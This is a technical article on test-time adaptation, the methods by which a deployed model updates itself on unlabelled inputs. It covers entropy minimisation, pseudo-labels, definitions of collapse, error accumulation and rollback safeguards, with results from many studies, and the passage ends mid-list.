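# Safe test-time adaptation: limiting and checking the changes a deployed model makes to itself

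## How a deployed model adapts itself

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a model after deployment, using the inputs it receives in use. Engineers train most machine-learning systems on a fixed collection of examples, then freeze the parameters (the numbers that training sets) before deployment. A frozen model does well while its inputs resemble the training examples, but loses accuracy when a sensor ages, a hospital buys a new scanner or the weather changes. Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of that accuracy during use, without a new round of training. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, dates the modern line of research to around 2020.

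### Distribution shift and the missing answers

A classifier trained on clear-weather photographs may receive foggy images from a car's camera. Fog doesn't change the correct label for a truck, but it reduces contrast and blurs edges, so the pixel values differ from those in the training data. Researchers call such a difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift. Formally, the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ is different in use than in training.

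Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from other kinds of shift, including label shift and concept shift. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. In a concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as when road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry weather mean "unsafe" in the wet. Most adaptation methods target covariate shift, and a method that handles fog can fail when the mix of classes changes.

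In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with heavy artificial fog added. The frozen model classified 73.5% of the foggy images correctly. One simple adaptation, which recomputes some internal averages on the foggy images, raised that to 84.7%. On the hundred-class version of the benchmark, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 57.8%.

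A model in use usually has no correct labels to learn from, because the car needs a prediction now and a person could label the image only afterwards, if at all. The original training data is often missing too, because it is too bulky to ship with the model, private or commercially valuable. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) named this setting, where only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs are available, fully test-time adaptation. It rules out ordinary fine-tuning, which needs labels for the new data, and classical domain adaptation, which needs the old training data alongside the new. It also rules out the earlier approach of test-time training, which adds a second task to the original training, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, and continues training on that task in use. A fully test-time method has to find a substitute for the correct answer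 in the inputs or in the model's own predictions.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The cheapest substitute is a pair of averages. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. For each channel (one of the many feature maps inside the network), the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

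$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In a frozen model with batch normalisation, the most common type in these experiments, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Suppose a channel had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on clear images, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. The old normalisation then turns an average foggy value of 6 into (6 − 4)/2 = 1, one standard deviation above average, and every later layer receives a distorted signal. Using the mean and standard deviation of the foggy images instead turns the same value into 0, which is correct for an average value.

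The gain depends heavily on the shift. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, recomputation raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 33.9% to 86.9%, but slightly lowered it on images damaged by JPEG compression, from 73.1% to 71.4%. The gain also depends on the batch, the group of inputs used to compute the averages. If nearly all the images in a batch show the same class, subtracting their mean removes the features that mark that class. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the same team combined recomputed statistics with predictions averaged over each image and its mirror image. The combination worked well on mixed streams, but when the images arrived grouped by class, much as consecutive frames from a car's camera do, its accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model.

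One remedy is to blend old and new statistics. With $n$ test images, the blended mean is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{N_0}{N_0 + n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N_0 + n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

so that a small batch moves the mean only a little. Someone still has to choose $N_0$, the weight of the training data. The technique also does little for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because their normalisation layers average over the features of a single input and keep no batch statistics to replace.

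### Lowering the entropy of predictions

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and the entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the classifier gives a foggy shape a 70% probability of being a truck and 30% of being a bus, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 nats. An update that moves the prediction to 95% and 5% lowers the entropy to 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199 nats. With two classes, entropy ranges from zero, when the prediction is completely certain, to 0.693 nats, when the split is even.

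"Becoming more confident" here means only that the entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.199. The entropy formula has no term for the correct answer, so the entropy falls by the same amount even if the shape is a bus and the probability of the right answer drops from 30% to 5%. A small step that lowers the entropy raises whichever probability is already larger, because the derivative of the entropy with respect to the truck probability $p$ is ln((1 − p)/p), which is −0.85 at $p$ = 0.7.

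Why would anyone train on this? Wang and colleagues pointed to a regularity: on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Their method, Tent, which appeared at a 2021 conference, is the origin of fully test-time entropy minimisation and still the usual baseline. It works batch by batch:

1. Discard the stored training statistics, and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each normalisation layer from the current batch.
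2. Output the predictions for that batch.
3. Compute the entropy of those predictions, and take one gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower it.
4. Use the new scales and shifts on the next batch.

Tent changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. This restriction matters because a single prediction can trivially reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the top class. Tent makes that harder by adjusting a few numbers that all the images in a batch share. When the entropy step could change every parameter, the adapted model never beat the frozen one.

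On ImageNet-C, a large benchmark with fifteen types of image corruption, Tent had an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the error was 40.8% for the frozen model, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so normalisation accounts for most of the gain there. In the same paper, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a model trained on handwritten digits and moved to photographs of house numbers, and it brought no improvement on two test sets with milder, natural shifts. Entropy is a usable signal on average, but it is a poor guide to any particular update, since the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the actual loss was only 0.22 over the whole of corrupted CIFAR-100.

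### Pseudo-labels and the averaged teacher

The model's own prediction is a more direct substitute for the missing answer. A prediction treated as correct for further training is called a pseudo-label. In the simplest version, the method takes the most probable class and trains on it if its probability passes a threshold. This is closely related to entropy minimisation. If the target is the model's full set of probabilities instead of the single top class, the standard training loss (cross-entropy) becomes the entropy formula above. The two methods also give similar results. In Tent's CIFAR-10 comparison, thresholded pseudo-labels gave an error of 15.7%.

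A model that supplies its own targets can confirm its own mistakes. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, put some distance between the source of the labels and the model that learns from them. Their method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, which start out identical to the frozen model. For each batch the teacher produces the pseudo-labels, and a gradient step moves the student's predictions towards them. The teacher takes no gradient steps. Its weights $\theta'$ follow the student's weights $\theta$ as a slow moving average:

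$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta$$

Maharana and colleagues give 0.999 as the typical value of $\alpha$. At that value, a bad student update initially moves the teacher by only a thousandth of the update's size. If the student then stopped changing, the teacher would need about 690 more steps to cover half the distance to it. CoTTA takes its final predictions from the teacher. As a further precaution for unfamiliar inputs, when the frozen model's confidence is below a threshold, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several randomly altered versions of the image to produce the pseudo-label.

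Because the teacher changes slowly, it can be wrong after a sudden, severe shift, and the student then trains on its errors. Mistakes that build up gradually in the teacher also fade gradually. Running two copies of a network takes more memory and computation than running one, which matters in a car or a phone.

### Language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token in a prompt is the correct continuation of the tokens before it, so the prompt itself provides training targets, which an image classifier's input does not. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers many methods, including TLM, which trains the model to predict the next token in users' prompts. This helps the model predict unusual legal or medical vocabulary. The targets are real text rather than pseudo-labels, but predicting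 the prompt's wording better may or may not improve the answer the user wants.

Other methods train the model on its own output. TTRL samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the most common one. TT-SI finds inputs on which the model is uncertain, has the model generate similar examples, and fine-tunes it on them before it gives its final answer. In SEAL, the model writes its own training data and chooses some of the training settings.

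One condition governs all the methods that take gradient steps on a substitute loss, for images or text. Write $g_{\text{sub}}$ for the gradient of the substitute loss (entropy, a pseudo-label loss, next-token loss) and $g_{\text{task}}$ for the gradient of the loss on the real task. A small step of size $\eta$ down the substitute gradient changes the real loss by about

$$-\eta \; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{sub}}$$

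The original analysis of test-time training established that, locally, the step helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and harms when they point in opposite directions. Computing $g_{\text{task}}$ requires labels, which are unavailable in deployment, so whether a given step helps has to be inferred from something else.

### What changes, and for how long

A deployed model can adapt without changing its weights. LAME, a method for classifiers, adjusts only the output probabilities, so that inputs with similar internal features receive similar labels. A language model can also sample several answers and return the most common one, without any training step. Correcting outputs takes less memory than updating weights, because gradient steps require the machine to store intermediate results. On one vision transformer, Niu and colleagues report 5,165 MB of memory for Tent,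 a gradient-based method, against 832 MB for plain prediction. Output corrections are also easier to undo, since the model itself is unchanged. Other methods fall in between, keeping the weights fixed but writing to a memory, such as a running average of the features of each class. A wrong entry in that memory can affect later predictions much as a wrong weight would.

How long a change lasts is a separate choice. Let $\theta_0$ be the frozen parameters and $L(x_t; \theta)$ the substitute loss on input $x_t$. Episodic adaptation starts again from the frozen model for every input or case:

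$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla L(x_t; \theta_0)$$

Continual adaptation starts each update from the result of the last:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(x_t; \theta_t)$$

Episodic and continual methods can use the same loss. An episodic method confines a bad update to a single case, but it also discards what it learned about a condition such as fog and has to relearn it from the next image. A continual method keeps both the knowledge and the mistakes. CoTTA was designed for continual adaptation, for example in a car that drives from sun into rain or out of a tunnel into glare. Two main risks of continual adaptation, according to Maharana and colleagues, are that errors build on earlier errors and that the model gradually loses what it learned before deployment. In the standard test, the model receives fifteen image corruptions in sequence, with 10,000 CIFAR images for each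 and no signal when one ends. At the common batch size of 200, this means 750 consecutive updates without a reset to the frozen model, and some researchers repeat the sequence ten times.

Researchers have developed many more methods since Tent, and stability has improved, but Niu and colleagues still list collapse over long streams among the open problems. Existing theory gives guarantees only for particular methods under particular assumptions. Much of the testing still relies on artificial corruptions, and for many methods, researchers tune settings such as learning rates and thresholds on labelled data that a real deployment would not have. Niu and colleagues advise changing the smallest part of the system that can capture the expected shift, and avoiding large, lasting updates where the feedback is weak or there is no good way to recover.

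That advice leads to three safeguards. The first is to limit which parameters may change and how far they may move from the frozen model. The second is to recognize uncertainty, and either keep doubtful inputs from driving an update or withhold adaptation altogether. The third is to check the adapted model's stability over time, so that an operator or an automatic rule can return it to an earlier state when it starts to fail.

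## What counts as harm from adaptation

A rule that returns a failing model to an earlier state needs a definition of failure. Researchers usually call the failure "collapse", but they don't all define it the same way, and some damage fits none of their definitions.

### Two definitions of collapse

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen model. They tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, in which one corruption gradually gives way to another while the overall difficulty stays constant. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the same network left frozen.

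A model can collapse by this definition and still work fairly well. EATA builds on Tent but learns only from selected inputs and penalises movement away from the frozen weights. A vision transformer adapted with EATA averaged 38.5% on the medium streams, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, but it had collapsed because the frozen transformer averaged 42.0%. An older type of network adapted with EATA scored only 8.7% on the hardest streams. The corruption itself caused that low score, not collapse, since the frozen version scored 1.5%.

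Whether adaptation counts as harm also depends on the length and content of the stream. On an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, the same vision transformer scored 44.4% with EATA and 40.1% when frozen.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse by the classes a model stops predicting. A model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a non-empty set of classes $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ for which

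$$\Pr\{Y_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \lim_{t \to \tau} \Pr\{\hat{Y}_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} = 0$$

Some classes still occur among the correct labels $Y_t$ at step $t$, but the probability that the model's prediction $\hat{Y}_t$ is any of them falls to zero. Hoang and colleagues regard this state as irrecoverable unless someone resets all the parameters to their frozen values. In one of their experiments, a badly degraded model labelled almost every living animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles in general.

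The two definitions can give opposite verdicts. Suppose ten classes are equally common and the frozen model has 60% accuracy:

- Model A has 55% accuracy on every class. It has collapsed according to Press and colleagues, but not according to Hoang and colleagues, since it still predicts all ten classes.
- Model B never predicts "truck" but has 80% accuracy on the other nine classes, which gives 72% overall. It has collapsed according to Hoang and colleagues, but not according to Press and colleagues.

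Model B might be an improvement for sorting a photo collection but would be unacceptable in a car. The definition based on missing classes also doesn't refer to the frozen model. If heavy fog alone stops a frozen model from ever predicting "truck", it meets the definition without having adapted.

Later papers use looser versions of the class-based definition. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a collapsed model as one that predicts only a few classes for all inputs. *CAMA* (2026), which adapts models that match images with text, applies the idea to a single batch, where collapse means that a few classes hold most of the average predicted probability. An operator can compute that average without labels. However, a batch that really contains mostly trucks produces the same pattern, and only labels would show whether the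 other classes are still occurring.

### Gradual decline

A model can get steadily worse for a long time before it meets either definition. Hoang and colleagues ran adaptation methods through the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. The error rates for three of the methods were as follows:

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 6 | Pass 7 | Pass 20 |
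|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 70.3% |
| ROID | 72.7% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 18.0% |

RoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with a memory of recent inputs, did not fall below the frozen model's accuracy until the seventh pass. By the sixth pass, its accuracy was already 18 points lower than on the first, so a check against the frozen model would have missed nearly all of that decline.

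ROID, which repeatedly blends the adapted weights with the original ones, shows the reverse pattern. Its error rate was far higher than the frozen model's from the start and then stayed level. That is collapse by Press and colleagues' definition, but Hoang and colleagues call ROID stable and say that it failed to adapt. The result doesn't show whether ROID still predicted all ten classes.

A small decline like TRIBE's can be an early stage of collapse. On the ImageNet version of the test, TRIBE's error rose slowly from 63.6% to 79.8% over ten passes, still just better than the frozen model's 82.0%, then reached 96.5% two passes later. The first ten passes alone would not have shown how close the collapse was.

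### Worse calibration at equal accuracy

Adaptation can also damage a model's confidence while leaving its accuracy unchanged. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

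$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a frozen model makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is zero. If adaptation raises the confidence to 85% without changing any predicted class, accuracy stays at 60% and the calibration error rises to 25 percentage points. If a hospital sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a doctor, the doctor would review all 100 cases before adaptation and none afterwards.

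*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. It uses ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify, and looks only at images for which the adapted and frozen models chose the same class. These made up 61% to 90% of the images, depending on the adaptation method. Adaptation could not change accuracy on them, but it raised confidence by 8.8 to 29.7 percentage points and calibration error by 8.6 to 20.3 points.

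Entropy minimisation has the same tendency, as expected of a method that trains a model to be more confident. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), calibration error roughly tripled when Tent adapted a model to CIFAR-10 images with one unchanging type of noise. This kind of harm can be partly repaired without undoing the adaptation. When an adapted prediction has lower entropy than the frozen model's, Jiang and colleagues flatten its probabilities just enough to restore the frozen model's entropy, which leaves the ranking of the classes, and so the accuracy, unchanged.

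### How an average hides damage

Suppose an adaptation method lowers the quality score by 2 points on 60 medical scans and raises it by 3 points on 40 others. The losses and gains both total 120 points, so the mean change is zero. A report that gave only the mean would suggest that adaptation had no effect, although it made the results worse for most of the scans.

Adaptation can make most cases worse while leaving the average almost unchanged. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took a frozen network that outlines the heart in MRI images and tested adaptation on 230 cases from a scanner manufacturer the network had not been trained on. Adaptation was episodic, with four update steps per case. They scored each outline by its Dice overlap with the correct one, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The mean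 change in Dice was +0.00006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0012 to +0.0014, but 58.7% of the cases got worse, by an average of 0.005, and 41.3% got better, by an average of 0.007.

These changes are small for a model with a mean Dice of 0.849, and the 58.7% includes every case with even a slight decline. The result shows that some cases improved while others declined, which the mean alone doesn't show, but it doesn't establish that 58.7% of patients would have received worse care. Wang and colleagues say the study doesn't validate anything for clinical use.

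Adaptation can clearly improve the mean while causing larger losses on some images. In the same team's tests on rainy street scenes, it raised mean intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area) by 0.023 but made 31% of the images worse, by 0.031 on average.

An average over conditions can hide harm in some of them. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent gained 13.29 points of accuracy on average, but each method was less accurate than the frozen model on six or seven combinations. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. A camera used mostly in light haze could therefore lose accuracy from a method with a large average gain.

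### Harmful accepted area

Even a score for each case can miss local damage. In one slice from the cardiac study, the frozen model drew a right ventricle where there was none, and adaptation greatly enlarged it. The Dice score excluded that structure because the correct outline didn't contain it, and the score rose from 0.55 to 0.56.

Wang and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, harmful accepted area, which looks only at the parts of the output that adaptation changed. Let $D$ be the set of voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) where the adapted output differs from the frozen one. The calculation has three steps:

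1. Divide $D$ into connected regions $R_j$, and ignore those smaller than 16 voxels.
2. Call a region harmful if the adapted output has more errors in it than the frozen output.
3. Divide the total size of the harmful regions by the size of $D$:

$$\text{HA} = \sum_{j:\,R_j\ \text{harmful}} \frac{|R_j|}{|D|}$$

If adaptation changes 100 voxels and makes the output worse in a single region of 60 of them, the harmful accepted area is 0.6. It was 0.90 in the slice with the false ventricle.

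When $D$ is empty, the measure is zero by definition. A system that discards every adaptation and returns the frozen model's output therefore gets a perfect score, however bad that output is. The team's router, which decides which cases to adapt, rolled back 130 of the 230 heart cases, and each of those scored zero automatically. The measure means little unless it is reported with accuracy and the number of rollbacks.

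The denominator causes a different problem because it depends on how much the system edits. In the example above, if further adaptation correctly changes another 100 voxels, the measure drops from 0.6 to 0.3, although the 60-voxel region is as wrong as before. If a filter instead removes a beneficial region of 30 voxels from the original edit, the measure rises to 60/70, or 0.86, with no new damage. On the heart scans, the measure fell from 0.186 after one update step to 0.129 after three, then rose to 0.177 after four. The drop doesn't by itself mean that there was less damage after three steps than after one.

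The measure also misses many edits. In 376 of the 920 heart outputs (230 cases at each of four steps), adaptation changed something but no region reached 16 voxels. On heart scans, the measure also counts only changes between heart and background, so it misses edits that wrongly relabel one part of the heart as another. After four steps, the measure was zero in 144 of the 230 cases, far more than the 95 or so in which Dice improved. Some cases with a lower Dice score must therefore have had a harmful accepted area of zero.

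The two measures also differ in how well a label-free signal can predict them. In the heart cases, the number of separate changed regions after the first update step predicted moderately well which cases would have a large harmful accepted area, with a ranking score of 0.716 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The same signal scored 0.434 for predicting which cases would lose Dice, so a safeguard tuned to one measure may do nothing for the other.

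### Choosing the reference

All of these comparisons with the frozen model use the same inputs for both models. A user might care more about whether the system still works as well as it did before conditions changed. Write $R_0$ for the risk (expected loss) under the old conditions and $R_t$ for the risk under the current ones. The total change in risk then splits into two parts:

$$R_t(\theta_t) - R_0(\theta_0) = \underbrace{R_t(\theta_0) - R_0(\theta_0)}_{\text{effect of the shift}} + \underbrace{R_t(\theta_t) - R_t(\theta_0)}_{\text{effect of adaptation}}$$

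Guha Majumdar and Saha's results give numbers for each part, if the mildest corruption level stands in for the old conditions. The frozen model's error was 13.1% at the mildest level and 43.5% at the most severe, so the shift added 30.4 points. Adapting with Tent lowered the error at the most severe level to 18.6%, which is 24.9 points better than the frozen model on the same images but still 5.5 points worse than the frozen model in the old conditions.

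Only a comparison with the frozen model isolates harm from adaptation and shows an operator whether a rollback would help. But the frozen model can be a very low standard. On night-time street scenes in the study by Wang and colleagues, its mean intersection over union was only 0.194, and adaptation lowered it to 0.182. Rolling back would undo that drop, but the system still could not interpret the road.

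A comparison with the old conditions is better suited to deciding whether the system is fit for use, but it can't identify the cause of a problem. An alarm triggered by a rise of more than 5 points in error would go off in the Tent example. If the operator then restored the frozen model, the error would rise from 18.6% to 43.5%.

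## How errors accumulate when a model learns from its own predictions

Training a model on its own predictions strengthens its mistakes as well as its correct answers. In continual adaptation, the strengthened mistakes affect the model's next predictions, which then become its next training targets. The strengthening can be seen in the arithmetic of even a single prediction.

### One entropy step

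Take a classifier that chooses between "truck" and "bus". It computes a score $z$, called a logit, and turns it into a probability of "truck":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A positive $z$ means the classifier answers "truck", and a negative $z$ means "bus". The derivative of the entropy with respect to $p$, given earlier as ln((1 − p)/p), equals $-z$. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the chain rule gives

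$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent subtracts this quantity, so a step of size $\eta$ changes $z$ to $z + \eta z p(1-p)$. Because $p(1-p)$ is always positive, every step moves $z$ further from zero without changing its sign.

At $z = 2$, the probability of "truck" is 0.881 and the gradient is −2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = −0.210. With $\eta = 1$, the logit rises to 2.21 and the probability to 0.901. This is a small improvement if the image shows a truck, but if it shows a bus, the probability of the right answer has dropped from 11.9% to 9.9%. A loss that used the correct label "bus" would have lowered $z$, with a gradient of 0.881, about four times as large.

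The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82%, then falls to 0.033 at $z = 5$ and to less than 0.0005 at $z = 10$. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* that a very confident mistake therefore gets almost no push in either direction. A loss based on the correct label would still push against that mistake at nearly full strength.

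*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways in which training can lower entropy without improving any answers. It can inflate the logits, which damages calibration but not accuracy. For example, doubling the logit $z$ from 2 to 4 cuts the entropy from 0.365 to 0.090 nats without changing the answer. Training can also pull all inputs towards one dominant class, which is called collapse. The risk is higher with weaker starting models, because their entropy gradients are less reliable.

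### Updates shared by many predictions

When a network is adapted by entropy minimisation, an update that makes most of its predictions more confident can reverse the rest, because all the predictions depend on the same adapted parameters. Entropy minimisation applied directly to a single logit can never change the answer.

Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified segmentation model, which labels each pixel as background or foreground. Suppose $n_0$ pixels have logit $-a$ (background), $n_1$ pixels have logit $+a$ (foreground), and adaptation can only add the same number $b$ to every logit. If most pixels are background and the initial confidence is at most about 68%, gradient descent lowers $b$ without limit, and after finitely many steps the model labels every pixel as background.

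With 80 background pixels, 20 foreground pixels and $a = 0.6$, each background pixel pushes $b$ down with strength 0.137 and each foreground pixel pushes it up with the same strength, so the average push is 0.082 downwards. As $b$ falls, the background pixels push harder and the foreground pixels push less. The 20 foreground pixels end up classified as background, even if all of them were classified correctly at the start.

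Real networks don't shift every logit by the same amount, so the theorem describes one sufficient route to collapse. The team's experiments are consistent with it. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images for which the model often predicts mostly background, one entropy-based method ended with a Dice score of 0.006, and entropy updates to the normalisation layers lowered Dice from 0.486 to 0.427. The same updates helped on VOC, a set of everyday photographs in which background is less dominant.

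*CAMA* gives a version of this result for many classes. Suppose the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, and its predictions have mean entropy $L$. Then the average probability it gives that class is at least $e^{-L}$. This lower bound is about 37% at a mean entropy of 1 nat and about 90% at 0.1 nats, so lowering the entropy forces the batch's predictions towards that class.

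Corruption can create this starting point by making the internal features of different images more alike. On the CLIP model in the same study, heavy noise raised the average cosine similarity between image features from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Tent caused six of the seven image-text models tested to collapse on some corruptions of CIFAR-10. In those cases, the models assigned an average of 61% to 96% of the images to one class, when the true share was 10%. With the seventh model, MetaCLIP, Tent raised mean accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5%, so the entropy loss alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses.

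### Why accuracy can rise first

Entropy minimisation can raise accuracy at first, even if it also strengthens mistakes. Press and colleagues showed this in a small example with two classes of points in a plane, a normalisation layer and a linear classifier. The shift rotated the points slightly and added noise, mostly across the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise, Tent moved the decision boundary to a good position, where it stayed. With stronger noise, accuracy rose as the boundary approached a good position, then collapsed as the boundary moved past it and the model began to use the noise to make confident predictions.

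The example also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing, and the team saw this in a real network. The growth became noticeable only well after accuracy had collapsed, so checking the size of the weights would have revealed the problem too late.

*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes experiments that left out some of the images, in one case choosing them by their initial entropy. The results suggest that the early gain may depend less on the accuracy and entropy of individual predictions than researchers had thought.

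### How far wrong labels move a model

Pseudo-labels create a similar feedback loop. Hoang and colleagues analysed it in a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Each input is a single number, drawn from one of two bell curves with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier keeps an estimate of each curve, assigns each input to the curve that fits it better, and then updates the estimated mean of the assigned class. For class 0 the update is

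$$\hat\mu_{0,t} = (1 - r)\,\hat\mu_{0,t-1} + r\,\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \hat Y_t = 0]$$

Here $r$ is the update rate, and the last term is the average of the inputs that the classifier labelled 0. This is the averaged-teacher update from CoTTA, with $r$ in place of $1 - \alpha$.

In this analysis, the only errors are class-1 inputs labelled 0. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of inputs labelled 0 that belong to class 1. If the true means are 0 and 2 and this share is 10%, the inputs labelled 0 average 0.2 instead of 0, and the estimated mean of class 0 starts to move towards class 1.

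Let $d_t$ be the distance from the expected estimate of class 0's mean to the true mean of class 1, and let $p_0$ be the proportion of inputs that belong to class 0. Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the change in this distance:

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le r\,p_0 \left( |\mu_0 - \mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1 - \epsilon_t} \right)$$

With equal classes, an update rate of 0.05 and 10% wrong labels, the first step changes the distance by at most 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9) ≈ −0.0056, so the distance shrinks. It must keep shrinking until it reaches 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, where the term in brackets is zero. If the share of wrong labels stays at 10%, the estimate settles at 0.2 and the classifier still has two distinct classes.

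Corollary 1 gives the condition for the drift to continue:

$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}$$

The distance falls below 1.8 only if more than 10% of the labels are wrong, and below 1.5 only if more than 25% are. Full collapse occurs at a distance of 1.0, when the estimate lies halfway between the true means, every input gets the label 0, and half the labels are wrong. The error rate therefore has to rise for the model to collapse fully.

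The theorem takes the error rate as given, but in a working classifier the drift raises it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the decision boundary lies midway between the estimated means. Moving one estimate from 0 to 0.2 moves the boundary from 1.0 to 1.1 and raises the share of class-1 inputs on the wrong side from 15.9% to 18.4%.

Hoang and colleagues simulated error accumulation with 6,000 inputs in batches of 10. At each step, they flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels, which added to the classifier's own errors. The share of wrong labels rose steadily until the estimated curve for class 0 covered all the data. The same classifier remained accurate without the flips.

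The update rate affects how fast the estimate drifts but not where it ends up. With a constant 10% of wrong labels, the estimate covers half the distance to 0.2 in about 25 updates at a rate of 0.05. At a rate of 0.001, typical for CoTTA, it takes about 1,250 updates. A short test can therefore make a slowly updated teacher look stable even though it would drift over a longer run.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports this pattern in real networks. Averaged teachers worked well in tests of the usual length but did not stop errors from accumulating in longer ones. A teacher that never changed often prevented collapse but sometimes slowed adaptation.

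### Twenty passes through the same conditions

A surveillance camera meets much the same lighting every day, so a method should at least cope with conditions it has already seen. Hoang and colleagues designed their 20-pass test, with images grouped by class, to check this. On ImageNet, where the frozen model's error was 82.0%, the results were as follows:

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 8 | Pass 20 |
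|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 65.4% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 61.8% | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.3% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Periodic reset | 72.2% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.8% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

RoTTA improved over its first three passes, so it would have looked like a good choice in a short test. PeTTA, the team's own method, tightens its limits on updates as the model drifts, and stayed near 60%. ROID was also stable here, although on CIFAR-10 it had done worse than the frozen model from the first pass onward. So error accumulation can be avoided on this stream, but a method that avoids it on one dataset may do badly on another.

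The order of the corruptions made little difference, as RoTTA also deteriorated when the team shuffled them before every pass. The order of the classes probably matters more. CoTTA's original evaluation, which mixed the classes at random, showed no such failure when it repeated its corruptions ten times. Twenty passes may also be too few to reveal a collapse. TRIBE's error on CIFAR-10 rose only slightly over 20 passes, but signs of collapse became clear when the team extended the test to 40.

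Classes whose features were already similar in the frozen network were the most likely to merge. This agrees with the two-curve model, in which classes with closer means merge after less drift.

### Batches and large gradients

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, looked for the properties of a test stream that make adaptation unstable. They identified three, all of which distort the averages in batch normalisation:

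- **Mixed shifts.** If one batch contains foggy, noisy and blurred images, a single mean and variance fits none of them well.
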